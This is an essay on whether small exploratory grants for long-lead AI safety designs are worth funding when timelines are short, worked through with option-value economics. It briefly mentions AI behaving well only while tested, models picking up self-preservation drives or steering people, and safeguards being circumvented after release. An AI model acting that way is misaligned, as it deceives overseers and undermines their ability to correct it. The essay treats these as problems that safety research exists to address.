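# The option value of small grants for long-lead AI safety designs under short timelines

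## Long-lead safety designs, short timelines and exploratory grants

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their developers never intended. Much of this research involves testing the systems companies sell today, monitoring them in use and studying their internals. Other researchers propose building AI differently from the start, so that its safety would come from how it is built and depend less on testing the finished product. Most of these proposals are long-lead designs, which need years of research before anyone could use them in a leading system. A funder interested in one often begins with an exploratory grant, a small, time-limited sum meant to find out whether a line of research deserves much more money. The funder is then free to provide or decline a larger commitment, called follow-on funding.

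Short timelines put such grants in doubt. Some people, including a number of forecasters and heads of AI companies, think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive within about three years. Suppose three researchers ask a funder for $500,000 to spend one year on a new design (the figures are illustrative). They admit that the year will not produce a safe AI system. It might produce a formal definition, a proof of a special case or a small prototype, after which the design would need five more years and a much larger budget.

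The $500,000 would buy one year of work on the design and whatever the funder learns from it, with no commitment to fund the other five years. The funder could object that the design will be ready three years too late, and that the same money would pay for a year of work on monitoring systems already in use. That may well be right. Whether the grant is worth making depends on what obstacles remain before the design can be used, and on how firm the three-year and five-year estimates are.

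### How developers train leading AI, and why it stays opaque

Today's leading systems are neural networks, enormous collections of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Nobody writes the rules that connect the two. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next word throughout a vast quantity of text, and a program adjusts the numbers to bring its predictions closer to the real words. In a later stage, developers reward whole answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs, and the program adjusts the numbers to favour answers like those. Improvements in capability come increasingly from this later stage, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international expert assessment.

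Either training stage may give a model goals that no designer chose. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a network trained to imitate human writing plausibly picks up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding answers for pleasing raters adds pressure to steer people rather than inform them.

Checking for such goals is hard because developers can print out every number in the network but have no reliable way to translate those numbers into beliefs, plans or reasons. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand the mechanisms of its models, but has since moved towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering"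 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Developers therefore rely heavily on testing behaviour, and tests can miss problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months and that users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Researchers pursue long-lead designs to get stronger assurance than testing provides.

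### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with the same three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI against both and produces a proof that others can audit, or at least a trustworthy upper limit on the probability of a violation. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification rules out sequences useful for producing pathogens, and the verifier approves a sequence only if its risk stays below a conservative bound. The AI that proposes the sequences can be as opaque as current models, because the guarantee comes from the verifier's check.

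The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan of n steps that the verifier has proved safe will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of 1,000 steps, that minimum is about 37 per cent if the error rate is one in a thousand, and about 90 per cent if it is one in ten thousand.

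Engineers can write an adequate world model by hand for an aircraft controller, but nobody can do so for the world economy or for the people who talk to a chatbot. Models learned from data tend to make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among the things that "remain challenging to construct", and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents verifiable world models as a vision, though with some encouraging early results.

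The specification is no easier. "Harm" has disputed edge cases, and a measurable proxy for it tends to stop tracking actual harm once a capable system optimises for the proxy. Automatic translation from plain language does not yet help much, because it often gets the meaning wrong, and a verifier would then certify the wrong property. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that translations into a formal planning language are grammatically correct more than 90 per cent of the time but have the right meaning in only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of cases.

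Verification methods also need more development. According to the same survey, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, finds that methods for proving properties of neural networks do not yet scale to the large general-purpose models that such laboratories use for planning. Even for ordinary software, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that proof of correctness remains rare in production systems. Still, verification is the part where AI is helping most visibly. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a post whose title says that language models are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale. A computer can check a proof without human help, but experts have to judge, field by field, whether a model of human physiology leaves out something important or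 whether a definition of harm matches what people meant. That work would probably take most of the years.

### Non-agentic predictors

An agent is, roughly, a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it prefers. A non-agentic predictor would answer questions about the world without preferring any outcome. The main current proposal for one is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might return 0.05 for the claim that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A language model also computes probabilities, but for which words are likely to come next. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a combination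 of intelligence, goal-directedness and the range of actions open to a system, and proposes keeping the intelligence while restricting the other two.

Two features of the training are supposed to achieve this. Contextualization rewrites the training text to separate facts from claims. "The Earth is flat" becomes the true statement that a certain person wrote those words, and the Predictor has to work out whether the claim itself is true. Consequence invariance means that the Predictor is never rewarded for the effects its predictions have on the world, so training gives it no reason to make self-fulfilling predictions. A developer could then use the Predictor as a guardrail on other AI systems. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, an example in *AI Safety* (2026), the Predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and ordinary code around it would block the action if the estimated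 risk of harm was too high.

Much of this is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must do but give no finished algorithm for it, and the method would have to work across an enormous body of text. Their argument for accuracy holds in the limit of unlimited data and computation, but any real Predictor would have to approximate a calculation that is intractable to do exactly. Under their safety theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error, multiplied by the factor by which training might increase that share. They give reasons to expect this product to be small, but nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice.

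To cut the link between predictions and rewards, Fornasiere and colleagues also need the Predictor to predict accurately what would happen if it gave a different answer from the one it gives, which is still an unsolved problem. LawZero plans to test each component at increasing scales. These tests take time because the larger ones depend on the results of the smaller ones, and success in a small model would not establish whether the method works in one as capable as the systems it is meant to guard.

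### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is further from engineering than the other two. Its goal is a mathematical theory of what an agent is, which researchers hope would let designers state and prove things about powerful AI that they can now only describe loosely. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why existing theory falls short. Standard models of rational choice place the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game who affects the game only through the controller, and assume the agent can hold every possible version of that environment in mind. A real AI is part of the world it acts on, so it is too small to contain a full model of that world, and it may be able to change its own workings. Demski and Garrabrant find theory missing in four areas: how such an agent should choose, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can create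 a more intelligent successor that keeps to its goals, and how it can avoid producing sub-agents that work against it.

One of their puzzles illustrates the difficulty. A program must take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would yield. Suppose it proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields nothing, so it takes the $5. That choice makes the statement "if the program takes the $10, it gets nothing" true, because in logic a conditional with a false first half is always true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about provability, implies that a program of this kind will find the bad proof if it searches for long enough, so extra thinking time makes things worse. The ordinary idea of "what would happen if I did something else" fails here, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of it for an agent that can predict its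 own choice.

The missing groundwork here includes basic definitions. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair lists among the open questions what optimisation is, how to measure it inside a system, and how to tell whether a trained network contains an agent. *Agent foundations*, an essay on method, concedes that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. According to *Our research agenda*, the field's problems lack well-defined criteria of success. That makes progress slow and hard to recognise. About a year into the work, Altair expected even incremental results to take years, with something that could become a paper by the end of the third year and a substantial body of results, possibly negative, by the end of the sixth. A funder who paid for only the first year of such a project might have very little to judge. Applying the results would take longer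 still. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which favours training methods, argued that even full formal solutions would leave a gap before anyone could use them to align real systems.

### The near-term alternative

The rival use for the money is near-term work, meaning safety research that people can use on present kinds of AI system within about 18 months. Most of it falls under three headings:

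- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network: researchers look for meaningful parts or patterns in its internal activity and try to work out what they do.
- Monitoring means watching a system's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of misbehaviour, during training or in use.
- Control covers measures that limit the damage an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause harm, chiefly by overseeing its actions and intervening in time.

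The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers already combine several kinds of safeguards across training, release and later monitoring, so that the failure of one need not be disastrous. The boundary between these safeguards and long-lead work is a bit blurry. A complete account of a network's mechanisms would take years, but the more modest interpretability work that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have turned to counts as near-term.

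### Lead time, deadline and three claims about money

A design can be used in time only if its lead time is shorter than the time left before the deadline. The lead time runs from the start of work until the design is ready for use. The deadline is the point after which a new safety design can no longer affect how the most dangerous AI systems are built. In the example, the lead time is six years and the funder expects the deadline in three, so the design would be finished too late.

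The deadline and the lead time are both less certain than they look. The deadline could come before very capable AI arrives, if companies settle on a way of building their systems and will not change it, or after, if people manage to contain the first such systems or governments slow the next ones down. Lead time varies between parts of a single design. Dalrymple and colleagues think that some pieces of guaranteed safe AI, such as chips that work only in approved places or DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, may be feasible even if the most ambitious versions never are.

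People who argue from short timelines to a funding decision often conflate three claims: that long-lead designs deserve less money than they otherwise would, that they deserve little, and that they deserve none. If a fund spends $20 million a year on AI safety, including $6 million on long-lead designs, "less" might mean cutting the $6 million to $4 million. "Little" might mean cutting it to $500,000, which would still pay for the team in the example. Only "none" would mean rejecting the team before anyone had read its proposal.

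It is fairly easy to argue that short timelines make long-lead safety research less valuable, since a nearer deadline lowers the chance of a design being ready in time, while near-term work keeps its value or gains some. Arguing that the research has little value requires an estimate of how far its value falls. Someone who thinks that short timelines make it a tenth as useful has a good reason to cut the budget hard, but a tenth of a large value can still exceed what the weakest near-term project would achieve with the same money. One can therefore give the field a lower priority and still support some work in it. Altair thought that one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI development than by joining agent foundations, but stayed with theory because it suited Altair's own strengths. Dalrymple and colleagues want money spread across cheap tests and ambitious guarantees because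 nobody knows when AI will reach each level of danger.

"None" is much harder to establish. It requires showing that even the most promising exploratory grant available would do less good than the last $500,000 the fund spends on near-term work, after counting what the funder would learn from the grant and could act on later.

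## How a small grant can be worth more than its expected result

The three researchers who want $500,000 will not produce a usable design in a year, but the funder may learn enough from the grant to get a much larger decision right. A funder who counts only the year's output would leave out that learning and value the grant at almost nothing. Economists worked out decades ago how to value this kind of learning, mostly for oil wells, land development and energy research, and the same calculations apply to grants with little change.

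### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. One unit is $500,000, which is the cost of the grant. Follow-on funding costs 50 units, or $25 million. A working design is worth 400 units, meaning that the funder would give up $200 million of near-term work to have it. Costs are also measured in near-term work given up, so a total above zero means that the money does more good here than it would have done there. Before any research, the funder estimates a 10 per cent chance that the design works.

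If the funder had to take or leave the whole programme today, its expected value would be:

0.1 × 400 − 50 = −10

The funder should refuse on these figures. But suppose the funder can make the grant and see the result before deciding about the 50. The year's work produces a promising result 80 per cent of the time if the design works, and 10 per cent of the time if it does not. In the second case, the team may have solved an easy special case that does not generalise.

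In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposals like this one, the design works in 100, and 80 of those give a promising result. The design does not work in the other 900, but 90 of those also look promising. So 170 of the 1,000 proposals (17 per cent) look promising, and 80 of those 170 (47 per cent) have a design that works. Of the 830 with discouraging results, only 20 (about 2.4 per cent) have a design that works.

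After a promising result, follow-on funding is worth 0.47 × 400 − 50, or about 138. After a discouraging one it is worth about −40, so the funder stops and loses nothing beyond the grant. Before the year begins, then, the grant is worth:

0.17 × 138.2 − 1 ≈ 22.5

The whole difference comes from the right to stop, since the design's chance of working and the cost of the follow-on funding are unchanged. A funder who committed today to pay for both stages whatever happened would expect to lose 11. The right to stop is therefore worth 33.5, nearly all of it from not spending 50 on designs that the first year has shown are not worth funding further.

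In the example, the funder will abandon a fifth of the designs that would have worked, because the test is imperfect. The grant will also end with a discouraging result and no further funding 83 per cent of the time, which could look like waste to anyone reviewing the fund's record. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, call that the wrong way to view an early stage that ends in termination, since the possibility of stopping made the stage worth paying for.

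### Paying to learn, holding back and stopping early

The value of information is how much a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning it before deciding. Ronald Howard set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) explains the calculation, which takes the expected payoff of choosing after seeing the information and subtracts that of the best choice available without it. In the example, the best uninformed choice is to refuse, which is worth 0. If the funder sees the grant's result first, the expected payoff is 23.5 before subtracting the grant's cost. The information is therefore worth 23.5, and the funder should pay anything up to that for it. A perfect test would pick out exactly the 10 per cent of designs that work and would be worth 0.1 × 350 = 35, so no preliminary study of this design could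 be worth more than 35 as a source of information.

Quasi-option value is the benefit of delaying an irreversible action when better information is coming. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions about developing natural land. Suppose a dam would permanently flood a valley. Building it now brings 5 in the first period. In the second period the dam will be worth either 60 or −40, with equal probability, depending on what the valley would have been worth unflooded, and the planners will know which before that period starts. If they consider only the average of the two values, 10, they will build now, because that brings 15 in total and building later brings 10. If they take the coming information into account, they can wait and build only in the good case, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 = 30.

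The prospect of learning has raised the value of leaving the valley alone from 10 to 30, and the difference of 20 is the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat it as a tax that a planner who ignores future learning should add to the cost of building now. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be the right one. For example, if the dam brought 25 in the first period, building now would be worth 35 and waiting 30.

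The value of information in the dam example is 15, which is 30 minus the 15 the planner would otherwise have expected. It is smaller than the quasi-option value because a planner who was about to build must give up the first period's 5 to use the information. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, proves that the two quantities are distinct, although one bounds the other.

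Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, similarly concluded that planners who replace uncertain quantities with averages will choose irreversible projects too often, even if they do not mind risk. His example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. In a laboratory experiment, Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will take a less irreversible position today.

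For the AI safety funder, the follow-on funding corresponds to the dam, since the funder can't get the 50 back once the team has spent it. Quasi-option value is a reason to wait before committing the 50, but it is not in itself a reason to make the grant, because in Arrow and Fisher's setting the information arrives with time whether or not anyone pays for it.

The theory that most closely fits an exploratory grant is that of research done in stages. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) studies projects that cost money at every stage, pay off only at the end, and can be stopped at any point. It also considers oil exploration, where a company can drill without testing first. Even if a well has a negative expected value, the company may do best to buy a cheap seismic test, which only provides information, and drill if the result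 is good.

Weitzman and his co-authors give a two-stage case that shows what drives the result. The first stage costs K₁ and the second costs K₂. The expected reward is R, and the first stage will either raise or lower that expectation by s, with equal probability. A funder who must decide once and for all should go ahead only if

R > K₁ + K₂

A funder who will stop after a bad first stage should go ahead if

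R + s > 2K₁ + K₂

The first-stage cost counts twice because half of all projects stop after the first stage, so the funder pays for two first stages, on average, for every project that continues. The funder can count s, which measures how much the first stage reveals, as an offsetting benefit. A cheap first stage that reveals a lot can justify starting a project that the funder does not expect to finish.

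Roberts and Weitzman consider the limiting case, in which the funder can review the project continuously. Under their assumptions, once the standard deviation of the final benefit (a measure of how uncertain it is) exceeds about 1.25 times the remaining cost, it can make sense to continue even if the expected benefit is negative before counting any costs. If no uncertainty is left to resolve, the decision reduces to the ordinary comparison of benefit and cost. It would be a mistake to apply the figure of 1.25 to a safety design, though, because it assumes that the possible benefits follow a bell curve and that estimates of them change gradually. A design may simply work or fail, and a single proof or counterexample could settle which.

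Their advice about order is more robust. If the stages can come in any order, the funder should begin with those that reveal the most per unit of cost. More chances to stop also help. If the first 20 of the 50 in follow-on funding showed for certain whether the design works, the funder would save the remaining 30 on each failure the grant had not detected, and the grant's value would rise from 22.5 to 25.2.

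### Four conditions

A short formula shows what the value of the grant depends on. Let *a* be the probability of a promising result if the design works, and *b* the probability of one if it does not. A funder who follows up promising results, and only those, gains 350 on each working design it backs and loses 50 on each failure. With a 10 per cent chance that the design works, the grant is worth:

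35*a* − 45*b* − 1

In the base example that is 28 − 4.5 − 1 = 22.5.

The result has to be informative, so *a* must be well above *b*. If working and failing designs both give a promising result half the time, a promising result leaves the chance of success at 10 per cent. Follow-on funding is then still worth −10, so the funder refuses it whatever the result. The option is worth nothing, and the grant has cost 1. But the test does not have to be very good. With *a* at 80 per cent, the grant is worth making until *b* reaches 60 per cent. The test fails if nearly every competent team can report something promising after a year, whatever the merits of its design. How often real grants avoid this is an empirical question.

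The result must also arrive before the funding decision. Graham-Tomasi stresses that it is crucial whether the uncertainty is resolved before or after the choice. If the fund's board allocates its large grants in June and the team reports in December, the board will rely on the original 10 per cent estimate and refuse. The small grant is then worth −1 again, even if the December report is excellent. If the design itself has a deadline, even a working design can be worthless by the time it is ready.

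An informative and prompt result can still be useless if it cannot change a later decision. Follow-on funding breaks even when the chance of success is 50/400, or 12.5 per cent, so a result matters only if it can move the funder's estimate across that threshold. Suppose that 60 per cent of working designs and 50 per cent of failing ones look promising. A promising result then raises the chance of success from 10 to 11.8 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the funder should still refuse the follow-on funding.

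The funder's initial estimate of the chance that the design works matters for the same reason. The table varies only this estimate and uses the same test and costs as the base example.

| Initial chance that the design works | Value of committing at once | Value of making the grant first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −46 | −1 | Neither |
| 5% | −30 | 8.25 | Grant first |
| 10% | −10 | 22.5 | Grant first |
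| 25% | 50 | 65.25 | Grant first |
| 40% | 110 | 109 | Commit at once |

The grant is the best choice when the funder's initial estimate of the design's chance of success is between about 2 and 38 per cent. This range includes cases where the funder would already pay for the whole programme without a test. At 1 per cent, even a promising result raises the estimate only to about 7.5 per cent, which is too low to justify funding the programme. At 40 per cent, the estimate would still be about 13 per cent after a discouraging result, so the funder would go ahead anyway and can skip the test.

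Someone also has to be able to pay for the second stage if the result is promising, and willing to stop if it is not. If the chance that anyone will have 50 to spend when a promising result comes in is *q*, the grant is worth 23.5*q* − 1, which is positive if *q* is above about 4 per cent. Willingness to stop matters more. A funder who grows attached to the team and pays for the second stage whatever the result turns a grant worth 22.5 into a commitment worth −11. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) makes the general point, for decisions about postponement, that neither flexibility nor learning has value to the decision-maker without the other.

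The last condition is that the funder could not get the same information more cheaply by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where information about a project arrives without anyone starting it, from dependent learning, where only starting the project produces the information. Only drilling an exploratory well can establish whether an offshore structure holds commercial quantities of oil, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. Independent learning strengthens the case for waiting, and dependent learning the case for at least a small start. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier shows that the case for waiting can disappear altogether when only an irreversible commitment yields new information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as the example.

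Exploratory grants sit a little awkwardly between the two. Research on a design does not happen by itself, but the people who pay for it need not be this particular funder. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that another group will publish an equally good test of the design next year. A funder who waits, and makes the grant only if nobody else has done the work, can expect:

0.6 × 23.5 + 0.4 × 22.5 = 23.1

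Making the grant now is worth 22.5. Waiting is worth 0.6 more, because the funder can expect to save that much grant money. If delay reduced the expected value by more than 0.6, making the grant now would be better. And if nobody else is working on the design, a year of waiting produces no result. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, states the general rule that delay has no benefit if it cannot resolve the ignorance that motivated it.

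### Can option value justify any grant?

A sceptic might object that this reasoning would justify funding any proposal, because every proposal has some chance of working, every year of research teaches somebody something, and a funder can always stop funding it.

They are not enough, because each of the four conditions excludes real proposals. If Altair's timetable for agent foundations is right, a one-year grant would probably fail as a test even if the research were excellent. A funder might support the work for other reasons, or offer three years of funding, but could not justify a one-year grant by its option value. A proposal to examine a design that a well-funded laboratory is already testing would probably fail the condition about waiting. A proposal would probably also fail if its backers admit that no result would persuade anyone to pay for the next stage, because the result could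 not change a decision.

Weitzman and his co-authors nearly rejected a research programme when they applied the same method to synthetic fuels. In 1980 the US government was considering spending $10 billion on subsidies to learn what it would cost to make liquid fuel from coal, enough to build and run three to five full-sized plants. They argued that the government should ask whether the technology looked good enough to be worth "a further look", rather than whether to launch a crash programme. They calculated that the option value justified a further look only if the fuel appeared to cost at most $11 a barrel more than oil. Their current estimate of the gap was $14, so if the gap were going to stay there, the government should have spent none of the $10 billion. They recommended starting only because they thought a plausible rise in oil prices would narrow the gap by 1990, so the recommendation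 is only as good as that forecast.

Exaggerating the stakes cannot rescue a weak grant either. If a working design is worth 4,000 rather than 400 and nothing else changes, committing to the whole programme at once is worth 350. Even after a discouraging result, the remaining 2.4 per cent chance of success is worth about 96, well above the 50 it costs to continue. The funder would therefore continue whatever the first year showed, so the information and the option to stop are worth nothing. Anyone who really believes the larger figure should ask for the 50 now and defend that request on its expected value alone.

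There is a limit on the number of grants as well. Imagine a fund that could make many grants like the one in the example, each for a different design, but has enough follow-on money for only one. The second grant matters only if the first disappoints, the third only if the first two do, and so on. Since each has an 83 per cent chance of disappointing, the *n*th grant is worth:

0.83ⁿ⁻¹ × 23.5 − 1

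The seventeenth grant is the last one worth making, and only barely. In practice the limit would probably come sooner, because a fund would start with its best proposals and similar designs tend to fail for similar reasons.

The sceptic's objection to the inputs is stronger. Nobody knows that a design has a 10 per cent chance of working or that it would be worth $200 million, and a funder who wants to make the grant can choose numbers that justify it. In the example, the chance of success alone could fall from 10 per cent to just over 2 per cent, or the value of the design alone from 400 to about 119, before the grant stopped being worthwhile. But if both are half what the funder thought, the grant's net value falls from 22.5 to 0.25. People who like a design will tend to overestimate both, so a positive net value calculated by its supporters is weak evidence that the grant is worthwhile.

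A funder can decide in advance what result would justify continuing, and treat an ordinary result as a reason to stop. Weitzman and his co-authors wanted the government to abandon synthetic fuels if a disaster occurred, but also if expectations stayed the same for some time. Similarly, the design in the base example began below the 12.5 per cent line, so if its chance of success is still 10 per cent after a productive year, the funder should decline to pay for the rest.

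## What a deadline does to the value of the option

In the worked example so far, a working design has been worth 400 units no matter when it is finished. From here on, a design that misses the deadline is worth nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the design, if it works, is ready in time.

The grant backs a design that works 8 per cent of the time, and each of these is now worth 400*q* on average, which contributes 32*q*. The funder pays the 50 in follow-on funding 17 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 8.5, and always pays 1 for the grant. The grant's net value is therefore:

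32*q* − 9.5

| Chance of being ready in time (*q*) | Follow-on funding after a promising result | Net value of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 22.5 |
| 0.75 | 91 | 14.5 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | −3 (refuse) | −1 |
| 0.1 | −31 (refuse) | −1 |

The grant is worth its cost only if *q* is above about 0.30. Below about 0.27, the follow-on funding would cost more than it is worth even after a promising result, so the funder would refuse it whatever the team found, and the option is worth nothing. Between 0.27 and 0.30, the option has some value, but less than the grant costs.

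These thresholds depend on the other inputs. If short timelines double the value of near-term work, the design is worth only 200 units of that work, and *q* has to exceed 0.59. If a design that misses the deadline still has a tenth of its value, perhaps because it improves the safety of less dangerous systems, the threshold falls to 0.22.

A funder's best guess about the deadline does not determine *q*. For a design with a lead time of exactly six years, *q* is the probability that the deadline is more than six years away. A funder who sees an even chance of the deadline coming within three years could put *q* at 5 per cent or at 30 per cent, depending on how likely they think their guess is to be badly wrong.

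### Learning about timelines during the grant

So far we have assumed that the funder learns only whether the design looks promising. But the funder can also watch a year of AI progress while the team works.

Suppose *q* is equally likely to turn out to be 0.5 or 0.1, and the funder will know which by the time the team reports. If it is 0.5, the option to continue is worth 32 × 0.5 − 8.5 = 7.5. If it is 0.1, the funder declines the follow-on funding and the option is worth nothing. The grant is then worth:

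0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 2.75

With *q* fixed at 0.3, the average of the two, the grant is worth only 0.1. The extra 2.65 comes from not having to spend the 50 when the design would probably be late. A funder who is unsure about timelines may therefore have more reason to explore than one who is confident of the average.

Uncertainty alone doesn't do this, because news about timelines has to meet the same conditions as the grant's own result. If the news arrives only after the funder has paid the 50, the grant is worth 0.1 again. If *q* will turn out to be either 0.9 or 0.5, the funder will back a promising design either way, so the grant is worth 12.9 whether or not anyone finds out which value is right.

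### Investment lags and the cost of waiting

If news about timelines is coming anyway, the funder could wait for it before making even the small grant. Option theory usually favours waiting in such cases, as it did for the dam. Economists have found that the advice changes when a project takes years to complete.

Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, studied projects on which a firm can spend only a limited amount each year, can stop and restart, and earns nothing until the work is finished. Each year's spending buys the right to continue to the next. The firm should build only while the expected value of the finished project is above a threshold, which is highest at the start, when most of the cost remains. A long construction time matters most when uncertainty is high, delay is costly and the maximum rate of building is low. All three conditions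 apply to long-lead designs, and in this model they are reasons to require a high expected value before starting a project.

Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996), in *Investment Lags*, found that a long lag can instead make it right to start sooner when the future is uncertain. In their model, a firm can limit its losses by abandoning a project if prices turn out badly, but a firm that waits for good prices before building misses them while it builds.

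Suppose a plant costs 30 to build. In five years, prices are equally likely to be high, making the plant worth 100, or low, in which case the firm will close it and get nothing. If the plant could be built overnight, the firm should wait and build only if prices are high, which is worth 0.5 × 70 = 35. If the plant takes five years to build, starting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20. If the firm waits instead, the plant opens five years after the firm learns the price. If high prices have faded by then and the plant is worth only 40, waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. More uncertainty strengthens the case for starting now. If the high-price value rises to 140 and low prices fall further, the firm still closes the plant when prices are low, so starting now is worth 0.5 × 140 − 30 = 40.

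The same comparison works for the grant. A funder who expects to learn within a year whether *q* is 0.5 or 0.1 could wait, and make the grant only if it is 0.5. If the delay did no harm, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (32 × 0.5 − 9.5) = 3.25, more than the 2.75 from starting now. But the design would be ready a year later. If that lowers the higher value of *q* from 0.5 to below about 0.47, the funder should start now.

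Waiting a year would usually lower a long-lead design's chance of being ready by more than three percentage points. Suppose that in the good case the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 12 years. A design that needs six years has a 50 per cent chance of being ready if it starts now and about a 42 per cent chance if it starts a year later. Waiting is then worth about 1.9. However, this supports starting only the cheap stage.

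### Saving money and saving labour

A funder can save money for later, but not a researcher's time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2014) examined this difference in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asking whether a year of work on a catastrophic risk does more good early or shortly before the risk arrives.

One reason to work late is that people foresee the distant future poorly, so those who start long before a problem arrives may prepare for the wrong version of it. Ord thought that three other considerations favour working early. It is easier to change a field's direction before it has built up momentum, people who improve their skills early benefit for longer, and a movement that recruits early has more time to grow. He concluded that work aimed directly at a specific problem tends to be best done close to the time, and that setting a direction, learning and recruiting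 are best done well before.

If timelines are short, it is already late in Ord's sense. This favours near-term work, because growth has little time left to compound and researchers can study systems that probably resemble the dangerous ones. But his argument applies most easily to work that could be done early or late. If a design needs six years of sequential steps, researchers can't do them all in the final year, even if they see the problem clearly by then.

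A simple spending model illustrates what goes wrong if research lead times are left out. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* treats AI safety donors as a single fund that chooses each decade how much to spend and how much to invest. In the model, the best peak spending rate is 3 per cent of the fund a year if the median date for human-level AI is around 2050, and 5 per cent if it is only a decade away. Shorter timelines therefore mean faster spending, but it is still surprisingly slow. The model assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a fund that followed it could approach the deadline with plenty of money but too little time to complete a six-year research programme.

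### Forecasts and measured acceleration

How likely a six-year design is to be in time depends on forecasts that have changed a great deal this year. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development within two years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give the group's forecasts as of 10 November 2026. They use two milestones:

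- A superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Extending the trend in AI systems' research judgement gives a date of July or September 2027, while extending AI company staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The forecasters' full model, adjusted to fit the latest evidence, has a median of February 2027.

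A few months ago, the same group expected much slower progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that by August the forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

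Lifland and colleagues changed their minds most in response to a measurement by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. From these two figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without that help. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

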